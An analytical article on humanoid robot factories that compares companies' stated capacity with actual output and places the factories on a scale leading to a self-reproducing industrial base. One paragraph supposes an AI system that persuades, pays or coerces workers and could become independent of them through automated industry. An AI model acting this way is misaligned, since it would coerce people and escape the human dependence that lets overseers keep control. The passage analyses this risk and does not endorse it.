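# Robots Building Robots: Humanoid Factories and the Distance to Self-Reproduction

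## What "robots building robots" can mean

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot with arms and a roughly human shape, usually on two legs, made to work in places laid out for people. Until recently, engineers built humanoids a few at a time, as prototypes. Several companies have now opened or begun to build factories just for humanoids, and some say their robots will help make more robots. In March 2025, the US company Figure announced BotQ, a plant that could make up to 12,000 robots a year. Figure wrote in *BotQ* that its humanoids would help build other humanoids and that "this will take place this year".

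Figure promised that humanoids would carry goods between stations, in place of conveyor belts, and assemble some key components under human supervision. heise online's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots* describes a plan in which machines do part of the production and workers do the rest by hand. Figure's announcement also mentions a robotic station, of a kind car plants have had for decades, that picks up, scans and tests every battery cell before it goes into a pack. That station alone makes "robots building robots" true of BotQ, even if no humanoid ever works there. In its account of the plant in spring 2026, Figure says it sends finished robots to its research groups, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses. It doesn't list its own assembly lines. Humanoids may still work on them, but one would expect a company to mention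 it.

The Chinese company UBTech used the phrase more boldly in September 2026, when it said that a new plant in Liuzhou fully realises the model of robots building robots (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*). The humanoids there unload, stack and move materials. The same phrase can therefore describe a robot that moves boxes or an industry that runs without people from the mine to the finished machine. Telling these apart requires knowing what goes into a humanoid and where it all comes from.

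### The parts of a humanoid

Much of the difficulty is in the joints. An actuator is the motor, gearing, sensors and electronics that move one joint. A humanoid needs about 30 of them, based on Figure's planning, which equates 100,000 robots with 3 million actuators. Other counts differ, mostly because of the hands. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives 20 to 40 actuators for a humanoid's main structure. For Tesla's Optimus, it gives 28 in the body and another 50 in the latest hands. A conventional industrial robot has at most seven axes.

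Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, while a knee or an elbow must turn slowly with high torque, so most joints need a gear. Many designers choose a strain-wave gear, also called a harmonic drive. An oval plug on the motor shaft turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outside, and presses those teeth into a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth, usually two more. With a difference of two, each full turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, so if the cup has 200 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. The gear is compact and has almost no play, but the cup bends with every turn of the motor and eventually fails from metal fatigue. Other joints use planetary gears, in which small wheels circle a central one, or a precision screw that converts rotation into a straight push.

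Hands pose the same problems in less space and also need a sense of touch. Each hand of Figure's current model, the Figure 03, has a camera in the palm and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. Figure developed the sensors itself after it found none on the market that would survive real use. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp et al., 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, puts dexterous hands in its highest cost class. In the researchers' own tests, two-legged humanoids showed heavy wear, heat build-up and a lack of dexterity.

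The remaining parts are closer to things that other industries already make in bulk. The Figure 03's battery stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for about five hours, and its stamped-steel and die-cast aluminium case doubles as part of the torso, according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. Most makers buy a ready-made computer module, often from Nvidia. McKinsey estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Its breakdown, below, counts the hands mostly under actuators and sensors, and wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest.

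| Part group | What it contains | Share of parts cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Motors, gears, screws, position sensors, drive electronics | 40–60% |
| Sensing | Cameras, depth sensors, balance sensors, force and touch sensors | 10–20% |
| Computing and control | AI computer, controllers | 10–15% |
| Structure | Frame, castings, outer shell | 5–10% |
| Battery | Cells, case, management electronics | 5–10% |

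### From ore to a tested robot

The path of a single magnet shows the production chain. A mine digs up rare-earth ore. A chemical plant separates the neodymium, and a magnet maker combines it with iron and boron. According to McKinsey, China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the refining and magnet processing. A motor factory fixes the magnet to a rotor and winds the copper coils that surround it. An actuator line joins the motor to a gear, a position sensor and a circuit board. The actuator goes into an arm, which is a module, meaning a finished unit that final assembly can attach to the torso along with the hands, battery and other parts. At BotQ, every robot then goes through more than 80 functional tests, followed by squats, shoulder presses and jogging repeated thousands of times to expose early faults.

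The supply chain for a humanoid robot runs from ore and chemicals through materials, components and modules to final assembly and testing. Every humanoid maker joins this chain at some point and buys whatever comes before it. Figure joins mainly at the modules. It assembles actuators, hands and batteries itself, then the whole robot, but relies on outside vendors for many of the individual parts, including more than three dozen kinds of goods that require special processes such as motor winding or precision optics. The company calls this vertical integration, which is fair compared with a firm that contracts out production, but the description applies only to the last part of the chain.

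A second supply chain provides the machines and tools that make the parts. Bezold and colleagues point out that several actuator components have never been produced on an industrial scale, and that a shortage of high-precision grinding machines limits the supply of screws. Figure's switch from cutting parts to moulding them also depends on this second chain. Parts that used to spend more than a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now come out of a steel mould in under 20 seconds, and the saving grows with every robot that shares the mould. But someone has to make the mould, probably outside the robot plant.

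### Five levels

There is no agreed scale for claims of this kind, and no company uses the one below in its reporting. Each level adds another part of the production chain to the work that robots do.

1. Robots carry parts. UBTech's humanoids do this at Liuzhou when they unload and stack materials.
2. Robots do some of the assembly. A robot arm fastens a cover onto a torso, say, and a worker at the next bench plugs in the cables.
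3. Robots do all the final assembly. Lorries deliver finished arms, hands, batteries and torsos, and no person handles the robot until it walks off the line.
4. Robots also make the components. They wind the motors, grind the gears, cast the frame and produce the battery cells.
5. Robots also supply the machines, the materials and the energy. The best-known example exists only on paper. It is the lunar factory from a NASA summer study of 1980, which Freitas and Gilbreath edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The chapter on it, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes an automated plant on the Moon that could construct duplicates of itself, which could then do the same.

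The levels apply to robots of any shape, so claims about humanoids must be assessed separately. At Liuzhou the humanoids are at level 1, but the plant as a whole is at level 2 because robotic arms take part in final assembly. People evidently still work there too, since final assembly also uses power-assist manipulators, which bear the weight of a part while a person guides it.

The levels don't have to be reached in order. A modern chip plant already runs with very little manual work, whereas threading a cable through a robot's shoulder is still mostly done by hand. Parts of level 4 have therefore existed for years in factories that have nothing to do with humanoids, while level 3 remains unfinished. Even the lunar factory, which would have supplied its own machines and materials, would still have needed human work, because its designers meant people to control it remotely.

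### Why final assembly is a small part of the work

A company that reached level 3 could show visitors a hall where robots assembled robots and no person touched the line. Nearly all the human work behind each robot could remain outside that hall.

The theoretical paper *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) gives the reason in general form. If a machine copies itself from a few parts that are already complex machines, joining them takes little effort compared with making them. The paper measures the "degree of self-replication" as the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of the parts it starts from, where complexity can mean the number of pieces. If an imaginary robot of 3,000 pieces arrives as ten modules of 300 pieces each, the plant that joins them scores 10. A plant that starts from the single pieces scores 3,000, and one that mines its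 own raw materials scores even higher.

Comparing costs gives a rough check on final assembly's share of the labour. Suppose that final assembly takes 40 hours of human work at $30 an hour, or $1,200. That is 4% of the lowest parts cost in McKinsey's range and less than 1% of the highest. The price of parts also covers profits, energy and machine wear, so it does not translate directly into labour. But many supplier factories pay well below $30 an hour, so each dollar of their wages buys more human time. Either way, automating those 40 hours would leave most of the robot's cost unchanged.

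Some of the remaining people would be in the same building, because a robot that can fit an arm to a torso does not replace the people who plan and support the assembly. Figure's manufacturing engineers divide the assembly into stations, choose the tools, design the fixtures that hold parts in place and work out how to test them. Others write the production software and look for the causes of failures.

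### Closure and the self-reproducing industrial base

Level 3 lacks closure, which is the share of everything needed to make a system that the system can make for itself. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), a plan for robotic industry on the Moon, uses full closure to mean that building replicas requires nothing further from Earth. The share can be measured by parts, mass, value or labour, and the results may differ widely. Computer chips weigh almost nothing, so a lunar industry that imported only its chips would be nearly closed by mass. Yet the same paper finds that as such an industry grew exponentially, the chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about space settlements, where the last few lightweight imports can constrain the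 entire system.

A self-reproducing industrial base is a set of mines, plants, machines and robots that can build a copy of itself and keep itself running without human work. A robot factory that buys its gears from another plant can still belong to such a base, as long as that plant and every supplier back to the mine also run without people. Humanoids might be a minor part of the workforce, which Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, pictures as robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases of all sizes.

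### What depends on the answer

Today a country that doubled its factories would soon run out of people to staff them. Manufacturing workers would remove that limit. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The calculation uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others. It assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do, and Binder does not think current systems are close to that.

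Binder thinks factories might well hire more people during the construction boom, before machines replace them. For now, the robots' abilities limit that replacement. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives say the machines still struggle with tasks that require intuition or a departure from routine. Binder also thinks full automation would weaken the leverage citizens have because governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers.

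AI systems also depend on people to build, supply and repair their chips, power stations and cooling equipment. An AI system that disabled or drove away these workers would therefore stop running sooner or later. This dependence is a real but incomplete safeguard, since a system might persuade, pay or coerce people to keep working, and existing equipment would last for some time without them. A self-reproducing industrial base would remove the safeguard, but a plant at level 3 would barely weaken it.

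One can judge a company's claim by working outwards from the plant. The first step is to compare its stated capacity, the number of robots a year that the company says it could build when fully staffed, supplied and running, with the number it has built. The next is to find out which production jobs robots do and which people do, and whether tests of humanoids on assembly work support the plan to give them more. The last is to trace what the plant buys, from the parts back to the chips, machines, materials and expertise behind them. One needs all these answers to estimate how many hours of human work still go into a robot, or how fast an industry could grow once it no longer needed that work.

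## Comparing stated capacity with output: BotQ and RoboFab

Robot makers publish several easily confused figures about their factories. Besides stated capacity, they may give a cycle time, which is the time between one finished robot leaving the line and the next. If a robot leaves the last station every hour, the cycle time is one hour, even if each robot spends days passing through dozens of stations. They may also give cumulative output, which is the number of robots built so far. The number of those robots that customers pay to use is the hardest figure to find.

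A short formula connects cycle time to yearly output:

robots built in a year = (hours the line runs in a year ÷ cycle time in hours) × share of those hours in which the line keeps that pace

Stated capacity assumes favourable values for every term on the right-hand side. A company can demonstrate a short cycle time in one good afternoon, but long running hours and a steady pace are harder to demonstrate because they depend on staff, parts, repairs and orders.

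### Designing a robot for volume

Figure plans to build up to 12,000 robots a year at BotQ, and it began by redesigning its robot. After building the Figure 02, its previous model, the company timed every process from making the parts to final assembly. It concluded that the number of parts and the way it made them added the most time to assembly. Figure had cut the Figure 02's parts from solid metal, which suited a prototype because engineers could alter a part just by changing the program. But this method was slow and expensive, so the company switched to moulding, die casting and stamping for the Figure 03. The engineers also tried to combine parts, because every joint between two parts takes time to make.

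The new processes require expensive tools before any parts can be made. Suppose a bracket costs $400 to machine, or $4 to mould with an $80,000 tool. Moulding becomes cheaper after about 200 brackets. If each robot needs one bracket, the tool adds $1,600 per robot in a run of 50 and less than $7 in a run of 12,000. A company that pays for such tools therefore probably intends to build in volume, so the redesign is better evidence of that intent than the capacity figure.

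The plant's tools are also specific to one design. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Adcock told staff the company had finished designing its next model, the Figure 04. Any part that changes shape will need a new mould, so Figure may have to rebuild some of BotQ's capacity. Adcock also said a Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor. That is plausible, because the predecessor was a machined prototype, but without a dollar figure the cost is hard to compare with that of other robots.

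Figure's largest number is for its supply chain, which it said in March 2025 could "easily scale" to 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years. This is a forecast about other companies' factories, for orders that Figure had not announced. It works out to 30 actuators per robot, but that ratio depends on the model. Koetsier writes that Figure's new hand has more actuators than an entire robot. If that means more than 30 in each hand, a robot with two such hands and 30 other joints would need over 90, and 3 million actuators would be enough for at most about 33,000 robots.

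### One robot an hour

In its spring 2026 report on the plant, Figure said BotQ had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. It also said it had demonstrated the cycle time needed to meet its Figure 03 production targets. Annual output at that pace depends on how long the plant runs.

| Running time | Hours a year | Robots a year at one an hour | Pace needed for 12,000 a year |
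|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-hour shift a week, 50 weeks | 2,000 | 2,000 | One every 10 minutes |
| Two such shifts | 4,000 | 4,000 | One every 20 minutes |
| Day and night, all year | 8,760 | 8,760 | One every 44 minutes |

One robot an hour falls short of 12,000 a year even if the line never stops, because that total requires 1.37 robots an hour. Figure says it will keep improving the line, and a second line would also close the gap. The production target for this model may now be lower than the 12,000 Figure announced in 2025.

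Figure describes the change as a 24-fold improvement in throughput, which is right only if the plant runs 24 hours a day. If it runs one eight-hour shift, output rose from one robot a day to eight. The report does not give the plant's working hours, so its hourly rate can't be converted into a yearly one.

First-pass yield, the share of robots that pass their final tests without rework, was just over 80%, so almost one robot in five needed repair. At 12,000 robots a year, that would be up to 2,400 repairs, or six to seven a day, each taking up a bench and a technician. It's unclear whether the hourly figure counts robots before or after these repairs.

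A low yield is normal for a new product with so many parts. BotQ's battery line had a first-pass yield of 99.3%. If each of a robot's 30 actuators had the same 0.7% chance of a fault that showed up only in the finished machine, the chance that all 30 were sound would be 0.993^30, or about 81%, so actuators alone would make almost a fifth of the robots fail. The plant therefore inspects parts when they arrive and at more than 50 points along its lines, because a bad actuator is far cheaper to replace before someone builds it into a hip. Figure says the yield was improving every week.

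### From 350 robots to 1,000

By the time of the spring report, BotQ had delivered more than 350 Figure 03s. Two other counts in the report help to check this number. The plant had made more than 9,000 actuators, enough for 300 robots at 30 each, and had shipped more than 500 battery packs. At that rate, 350 robots would need 10,500 actuators, but 30 is a round planning number, and Figure may not count the small motors in the hands. All three counts are consistent with a few hundred robots, while several thousand would have needed far more actuators than Figure reported.

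The counts also show that BotQ had only recently reached one robot an hour. At that rate, 350 robots take 350 hours, which is about two weeks of round-the-clock work or nine weeks of single shifts. BotQ started the ramp at one a day, so it built many of the 350 much more slowly. The claim that it "demonstrated" one an hour could be true even if it held that rate for only a few days.

At the November meeting, Adcock said that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03. That means it had built at most about 650 robots in the roughly six months since the earlier count, a rate of 1,300 a year, or 11% of the stated capacity. One 40-hour shift a week at one robot an hour would have produced about 1,040 in the same period, so BotQ must have run well below the pace it had demonstrated, or for less than one full shift. The estimate is rough because the 1,000th robot may have left the line some weeks before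 the meeting, but even twice that rate would leave most of the capacity unused.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the line works badly. A company about to replace its model has little reason to build thousands of the old one, and a shortage of a single part could also keep output low. Demand may be another limit. Figure uses the word "delivering" for robots that leave BotQ, but many of them went to its own researchers and data collectors. More robots produce more training data for Figure's AI model, Helix, so it can make sense to build them without a customer who pays for their work. But this internal demand stops growing once the research groups have as many robots as they can use.

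Figure has not published how many of its 1,000 robots generate revenue, and as a private company it doesn't have to. Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged robot Digit, has recently had to disclose much more.

### What Agility promised for RoboFab

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a robot that carries plastic boxes around warehouses and factories. In September 2023, the company announced RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant in Salem, Oregon, that it said could produce more than 10,000 robots a year (*Opening RoboFab*, 2023). It expected a "production capacity of hundreds" in the first year, first deliveries in 2024 and general sales in 2025. Because even the first-year figure was a capacity, Agility could have met it without building hundreds of robots.

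Agility has not published a running total of the Digit robots it has built. The best evidence comes from its stock-market listing. On 4 November 2026 it merged with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell company that had raised money from investors to buy a private business. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the deal raised about $465 million before expenses. Before such a merger, US law requires a detailed filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, called an S-4, which covers revenue, costs and risks.

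### Estimating output from the accounts

Agility's S-4 filing gives net sales of $1.8 million for 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the filing, finds that $1.55 million of those sales came from robots. It also finds only one price in the filing that a buyer had agreed to, which was $1.05 million for five robots, or $210,000 each, and that buyer was one of Agility's own investors. If other customers paid about the same, Agility sold about seven robots in the year when general sales were to begin.

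Agility's revenue then fell to $174,362 in the first half of 2026, when it sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*, from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), gives $625,000 for the first half of 2025. Revenue for the twelve months to June 2026 was therefore about $1.3 million ($1.78 million for 2025, minus $0.63 million, plus $0.17 million). Press figures of around $37 million for Agility's trailing revenue do not match these accounts.

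Sales alone understate what RoboFab built, because Agility prefers to rent out its robots. Under this arrangement, known in the industry as robots-as-a-service, the customer pays a monthly fee and Agility remains the owner. Agility records a rented robot in its accounts as a transfer from inventory to long-term property, not as a sale. From the opening and closing balances, Sankar calculates that Agility transferred about $10 million worth of robots in 2025.

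Dividing the $10 million by the cost of a robot gives a rough count. The parts for the current model, Digit 4, cost about $125,000, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a report on Agility's October investor day. That gives 80 robots. The true cost must have been higher, since it includes labour and overheads. Sankar infers from the cost of sales that Agility was spending well over $150,000 per robot. At $250,000 each, the count falls to 40. Robots still in stock would add to the count, but probably not many, because inventory used only $11.4 million of cash that year.

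RoboFab therefore probably built between 50 and 90 robots in 2025, including those sold, which is less than 1% of its stated capacity. This estimate rests on several assumptions and could be off by a factor of two, but it is very unlikely to be off by a factor of ten.

Less careful counts disagree widely. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) puts RoboFab's output at eight units per shift. At one shift a day, 250 days a year, that would be 2,000 robots a year. Their parts alone would cost $250 million, while Agility used about $100 million of cash in all of 2025. According to the website Robots In Life, 300 Digits had shipped by early 2026, most of them to Amazon. But 钛媒体, citing press accounts of the SEC documents, reports that Amazon's trials had ended by June 2026 and that Amazon was no longer on the list of active commercial customers.

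### How many Digits customers pay for

Most of these robots brought in little revenue. Agility's revenue from deployments and professional services was $213,349 in 2025, slightly less than the year before. Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for its next model, Digit 5. At that price, as Sankar points out, the 2025 revenue would pay for about 25 robot-months, or two robots for a year. Revenue from the first half of 2026 would pay for three or four robots over those six months, even if all of it came from rent. More Digits than that were at customers' sites, so some must have been on cheaper terms or in trials.

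The customers' own numbers are also small. Nexithon Technologies lists three robots at a Georgia warehouse belonging to the logistics company GXO. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has contracted for seven and was deploying three, according to press reports in April. The German parts maker Schaeffler has said twice that three Digits work in its US plants, while Agility's investor slides list eight. Crowe reports that Digits are deployed at all nine of Agility's customer sites, but Agility's October documents call these "committed" facilities, and a customer can commit to a site before any robot works there.

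Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours since it began counting. A robot working a single shift all year would log about 2,000 hours, so the total is about 33 robot-years of single-shift work. This fits a fleet of a few dozen robots much better than one of several hundred.

The warehouse in Georgia has the longest record. Digits there moved 100,000 totes between mid-2024 and November 2025. 钛媒体 converts this to 196 a day for the whole site, about what one worker handles in a shift. According to 钛媒体, GXO said in August 2026 that it had run 45 humanoid pilots with several suppliers and that none of the robots was yet in full production. GXO still ordered Digits for two more warehouses in October. It seems to be paying to learn how to use humanoids, which requires only a handful of robots now but may lead to larger orders later.

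### An order for 1,000 robots

Agility's best argument for a large factory is an order worth more than $300 million. One unnamed customer has ordered 1,000 Digit 5s on a three-year rental contract, at about $100,000 per robot per year. The filing describes the customer as a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility. For each robot ordered, the customer also receives 453 warrants, or rights to buy Agility shares, which take effect as the robots go into service.

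According to 钛媒体, under the order another batch of robots is released each time Digit 5 masters one of a series of jobs at an agreed speed. If the robot is too slow, RoboFab will have nothing to build. By November 2026 Agility had made about ten Digit 5s. It had planned to launch the model at the end of 2026, but now expects to deliver it to early customers in the first half of 2027 and begin general sales at the end of that year or in early 2028.

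Money may limit production as well. The parts for a Digit 5 will cost about $150,000 at launch, and under a rental contract Agility pays for them long before the rental fees cover their cost. A thousand robots would tie up $150 million, almost a third of what the merger raised, and the company was already spending about $100 million a year. Agility expects the parts to cost $75,000 per robot once it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year, but it has to finance the more expensive robots first to reach those volumes.

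Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, led a $201 million investment in Agility as part of the merger. 钛媒体 describes it as a shareholder, a potential contract manufacturer and a potential customer. If Foxconn started building Digits, Agility's output could grow quickly while RoboFab stayed small, and the Salem plant's capacity would no longer matter much.

### How a capacity figure misleads

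Small changes in wording can lower a stated capacity without any announcement. In 2023 RoboFab had the capability to produce "more than 10,000" robots a year. By June 2026, as The Robot Report relayed it, Agility had designed the plant to support "up to 10,000", which turned the old minimum into a maximum. Comparing announcements from different years will usually reveal such a change. Words like "designed to" and "capability" are also worth looking for, because they describe a building rather than its output.

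A capacity figure may also describe only the fastest part of a plant, while output is limited by the slowest supply of parts. If each robot needs 30 actuators and the actuator line makes only 20 an hour, the plant will finish two robots every three hours, even if final assembly could finish one an hour. To sustain one robot an hour, BotQ needs a working actuator every two minutes, along with two hands and a battery every hour. Module counts are therefore a useful check on stated capacity, and Figure deserves some credit for publishing them.

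Agility's low spending on equipment is also hard to reconcile with building 10,000 robots a year any time soon. A plant that is about to grow a hundredfold normally buys equipment first. According to Sankar, Agility spent $3.9 million on property and equipment in 2024 and $2.5 million in 2025, and it projects about $8 million for 2026 to 2028 combined. This evidence is not conclusive, since manual assembly needs benches and hand tools more than machines, and suppliers may pay for their own equipment.

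Agility may not use the full capacity under its own plan either. In the S-4, it outlines a scenario with about 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. It assumes that a robot lasts five years, so all the robots at work in 2035 would have to be built in the preceding five years, at an average of 5,000 a year. Even if Agility met these targets and RoboFab built every robot, the plant would on average be half idle into the mid-2030s.

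## Tesla, UBTech and the other large plants

BotQ and RoboFab each have a stated capacity of about 10,000 robots a year. Tesla wants to build a million a year in Fremont, California, and ten million in Texas. In China, UBTech has opened a plant with about the same stated capacity as BotQ, and PrimeBOT says it built 10,000 robots within two months of their launch. Some of these figures are for lines that are already running, and others are for a plant that is still only a steel frame. The robots also differ widely, from machines as tall as a factory worker to home companions that cost about $3,000.

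### Tesla's Fremont line

Tesla ended production of its Model S and Model X cars in May 2026 and began installing a line for its humanoid, Optimus, in their place. On an earnings call on 21 October, chief executive Elon Musk said that "early production" had started. He also said that the company had installed the "vast majority" of a line capable of building a million robots a year (Owens 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He expected reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer".

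At a million robots a year, the line would finish one every 32 seconds if it ran nonstop, or every 14 seconds on two 40-hour shifts a week. McKinsey counts 78 actuators in an Optimus with the latest hands, so the line would use 78 million a year, or about five every two seconds if it ran nonstop. By comparison, Fremont's car lines have capacity for a little over 550,000 cars a year.

Tesla is more cautious in its written reports. Its October report classes Fremont as an "Early Ramp" and sets no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Hale's *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (2026) points out that the report still has only a dash for Optimus's installed capacity. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also had a dash in July, but the line was still under construction then. That update did list capacities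 for several battery and materials plants in an early ramp, with a note that these included expected capacity. Tesla could have listed its planned million robots a year in the same way, but it seems not yet willing to count that figure as capacity.

Tesla has not published an output figure either. The best numbers come from the news site The Information, as reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week, or about a million a year.

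If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, Tesla was building at a rate of 16,000 to 26,000 a year, or about 2% of the line's intended output. That is at least ten times as fast as BotQ, which averaged about 25 robots a week between spring and November. The figure comes from one outlet's unnamed sources and covers a single month, so it is weaker evidence than a published count. But the report also describes fragile hands, misaligned parts on the line and suppliers that can't maintain quality at high volume, details a company would be unlikely to plant.

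Most of these robots stay at Tesla for testing, training and data collection. They are not the version it plans to sell, which must first pass stricter durability tests. Like Figure, Tesla can keep a line busy for a while by building robots for its own use. A few thousand might be enough for that, but building a million a year would require customers, and Tesla expects to ship to the first ones in 2027.

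### What became of Tesla's earlier targets

Tesla's new Optimus forecasts can be compared with its forecasts for 2025. Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* quotes Musk on an internal plan for roughly 10,000 robots that year, of which he expected "several thousand". Musk also predicted 5,000 for 2025, and Hawkins (2026), in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, thought it unlikely that Tesla had built that many. Later production figures support this, since Tesla was building only a few dozen robots a week in the spring of 2026, or 2,000 to 3,000 a year.

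In October 2025, Musk planned to have a one-million-unit production line by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla is close to meeting this target if it meant only that the machines would be in place. If it meant producing a million robots a year, Musk's latest estimate is late 2027 at the earliest. In January 2026, Tesla made a promise that was easier to check, that the first line would start before the end of the year, and it kept that promise.

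So far, Tesla has roughly kept its dates for starting a line but has missed its production targets by a wide margin. In his most recent forecast, in early December 2026, Musk said that Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). Hale notes that this repeats what Musk said in October and doesn't include a number of robots. Tesla designed the line to make 20,000 robots a week. Musk could fairly call even a tenth of that large-scale, since no maker of full-size humanoids is known to have come near 2,000 a week.

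### The Texas plant

The Texas plant is for the next model, Optimus 4. Tesla said on its July earnings call that the plant's target is ten million robots a year and that volume production will be extremely difficult (Statementdog, 2026, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Chinese-language transcript). By September, about six months after the site was bare ground, builders had put up most of the main steel frame and were pouring concrete floors (Zhou, 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*).

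Tesla built about 1.74 million vehicles in the twelve months to June 2026. Ten million robots a year would be nearly six times as many, or about one every three seconds, day and night. No one has shown demand on that scale for a humanoid at any price. Tesla's spending on the building is evidence that it intends to make a lot of robots, but a building of that size could also hold production lines for only one million a year.

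### UBTech's plant in Liuzhou

UBTech started production in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives a planned capacity of more than 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and a cycle time of ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 weeks with one shift working 40 hours a week. The line could stop for a sixth of a 2,000-hour year and still reach that total.

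UBTech's capacity claim is therefore more modest than it looks. One robot every ten minutes is the pace BotQ would need to make 12,000 robots a year on one shift. A line that kept up that pace day and night would make more than 50,000, so UBTech could raise its output several times over by adding shifts, without speeding up the line, provided that the parts arrived. The ten-minute cycle time is still only a design value, though, because the reports on the opening give the plant's capacity rather than the number of robots it has built.

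The Chinese state portal China.org.cn, in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (2026), reports that every finished robot goes through a test of more than four hours. At six robots an hour, the plant must be testing at least 24 at any moment. Its automated store holds 112 robots and would fill in about 19 working hours at full pace, so UBTech would have to ship robots almost as fast as it builds them.

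In the first half of 2026, UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes, but only 921 were full-size. 中华网's *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results, defines full-size as at least 160 centimetres tall, neither a toy nor remote-controlled, and with a minimum of onboard computing power. The new Liuzhou plant makes industrial models of the Walker S and Cruzr series, so the full-size figure is the one to compare with its capacity. Those 921 sales equal a yearly rate of about 1,840, or 18% of that capacity, and UBTech built all of the robots before the plant opened.

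The 921 robots were still a large jump from the same months of 2025, when UBTech sold about 45, judging by its growth figure of 1,947%. Full-size humanoids brought in 590 million yuan, or about $88 million, roughly 500 times Agility's total revenue for the same six months. That is an average of about $96,000 per robot, though some of the money may have paid for software and services. To fill one shift at Liuzhou, UBTech would have to sell full-size robots more than five times as fast as it did in early 2026. That increase is much smaller than the past year's twentyfold growth, but the next 8,000 robots are harder to sell than the first 900 because some early customers are buying only a few to test. UBTech lists Airbus, BYD and Foxconn among its partners but doesn't say how many robots each has.

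### PrimeBOT, AgiBot and Unitree

PrimeBOT makes two home robots, the Q1 and the T1, for companionship, teaching and filming. It belongs to Swancor, a materials company that the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot controls. Yicai Global's *China’s Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026) reports a launch on 20 September, the 5,000th robot on 25 October and the 10,000th on 8 November. According to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026), daily assembly capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days.

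If capacity rose steadily from 10 robots a day to 240 over 37 days, the line could have made about 4,600, close to the first 5,000 that PrimeBOT announced. But the second 5,000 took only 14 days, or 357 a day, about 50% more than the stated capacity. At PrimeBOT's stated cycle time of two and a half minutes, 240 robots take ten hours and 357 take about 15, so a second shift would explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the 240 may cover only one site, since more than one contract manufacturer is involved.

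The company also had a reason to announce round numbers quickly. Swancor's shares rose 20%, the exchange's daily limit, on the day after the 10,000th robot. The count is still probably about right, since contract manufacturers and shops would notice if thousands of robots were missing, but it covers all robots made, whether or not they were sold.

Neither model can be a full-size industrial humanoid. Zhang (2026) reports in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that both start at 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000. That is a tenth of the lowest parts cost in McKinsey's range for a humanoid. At this price a robot has to be small and light, with weak joints and simple hands or none. PrimeBOT's 10,000 robots are good evidence that Chinese factories can assemble small walking or moving machines very fast, but they are little evidence of how fast anyone could build a Figure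 03.

AgiBot itself reached 10,000 robots months before PrimeBOT did. It finished its 15,000th on 28 June 2026, less than three months after its 10,000th, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). That pace would be more than 20,000 robots a year, about twice BotQ's stated capacity, and it is based on AgiBot's reported output rather than its capacity. But the company counts "embodied" robots, which can be any AI-controlled machines with bodies. The 15,000th was a Genie G2, which has two arms on a wheeled base, and AgiBot delivered it to a customer's factory the same day.

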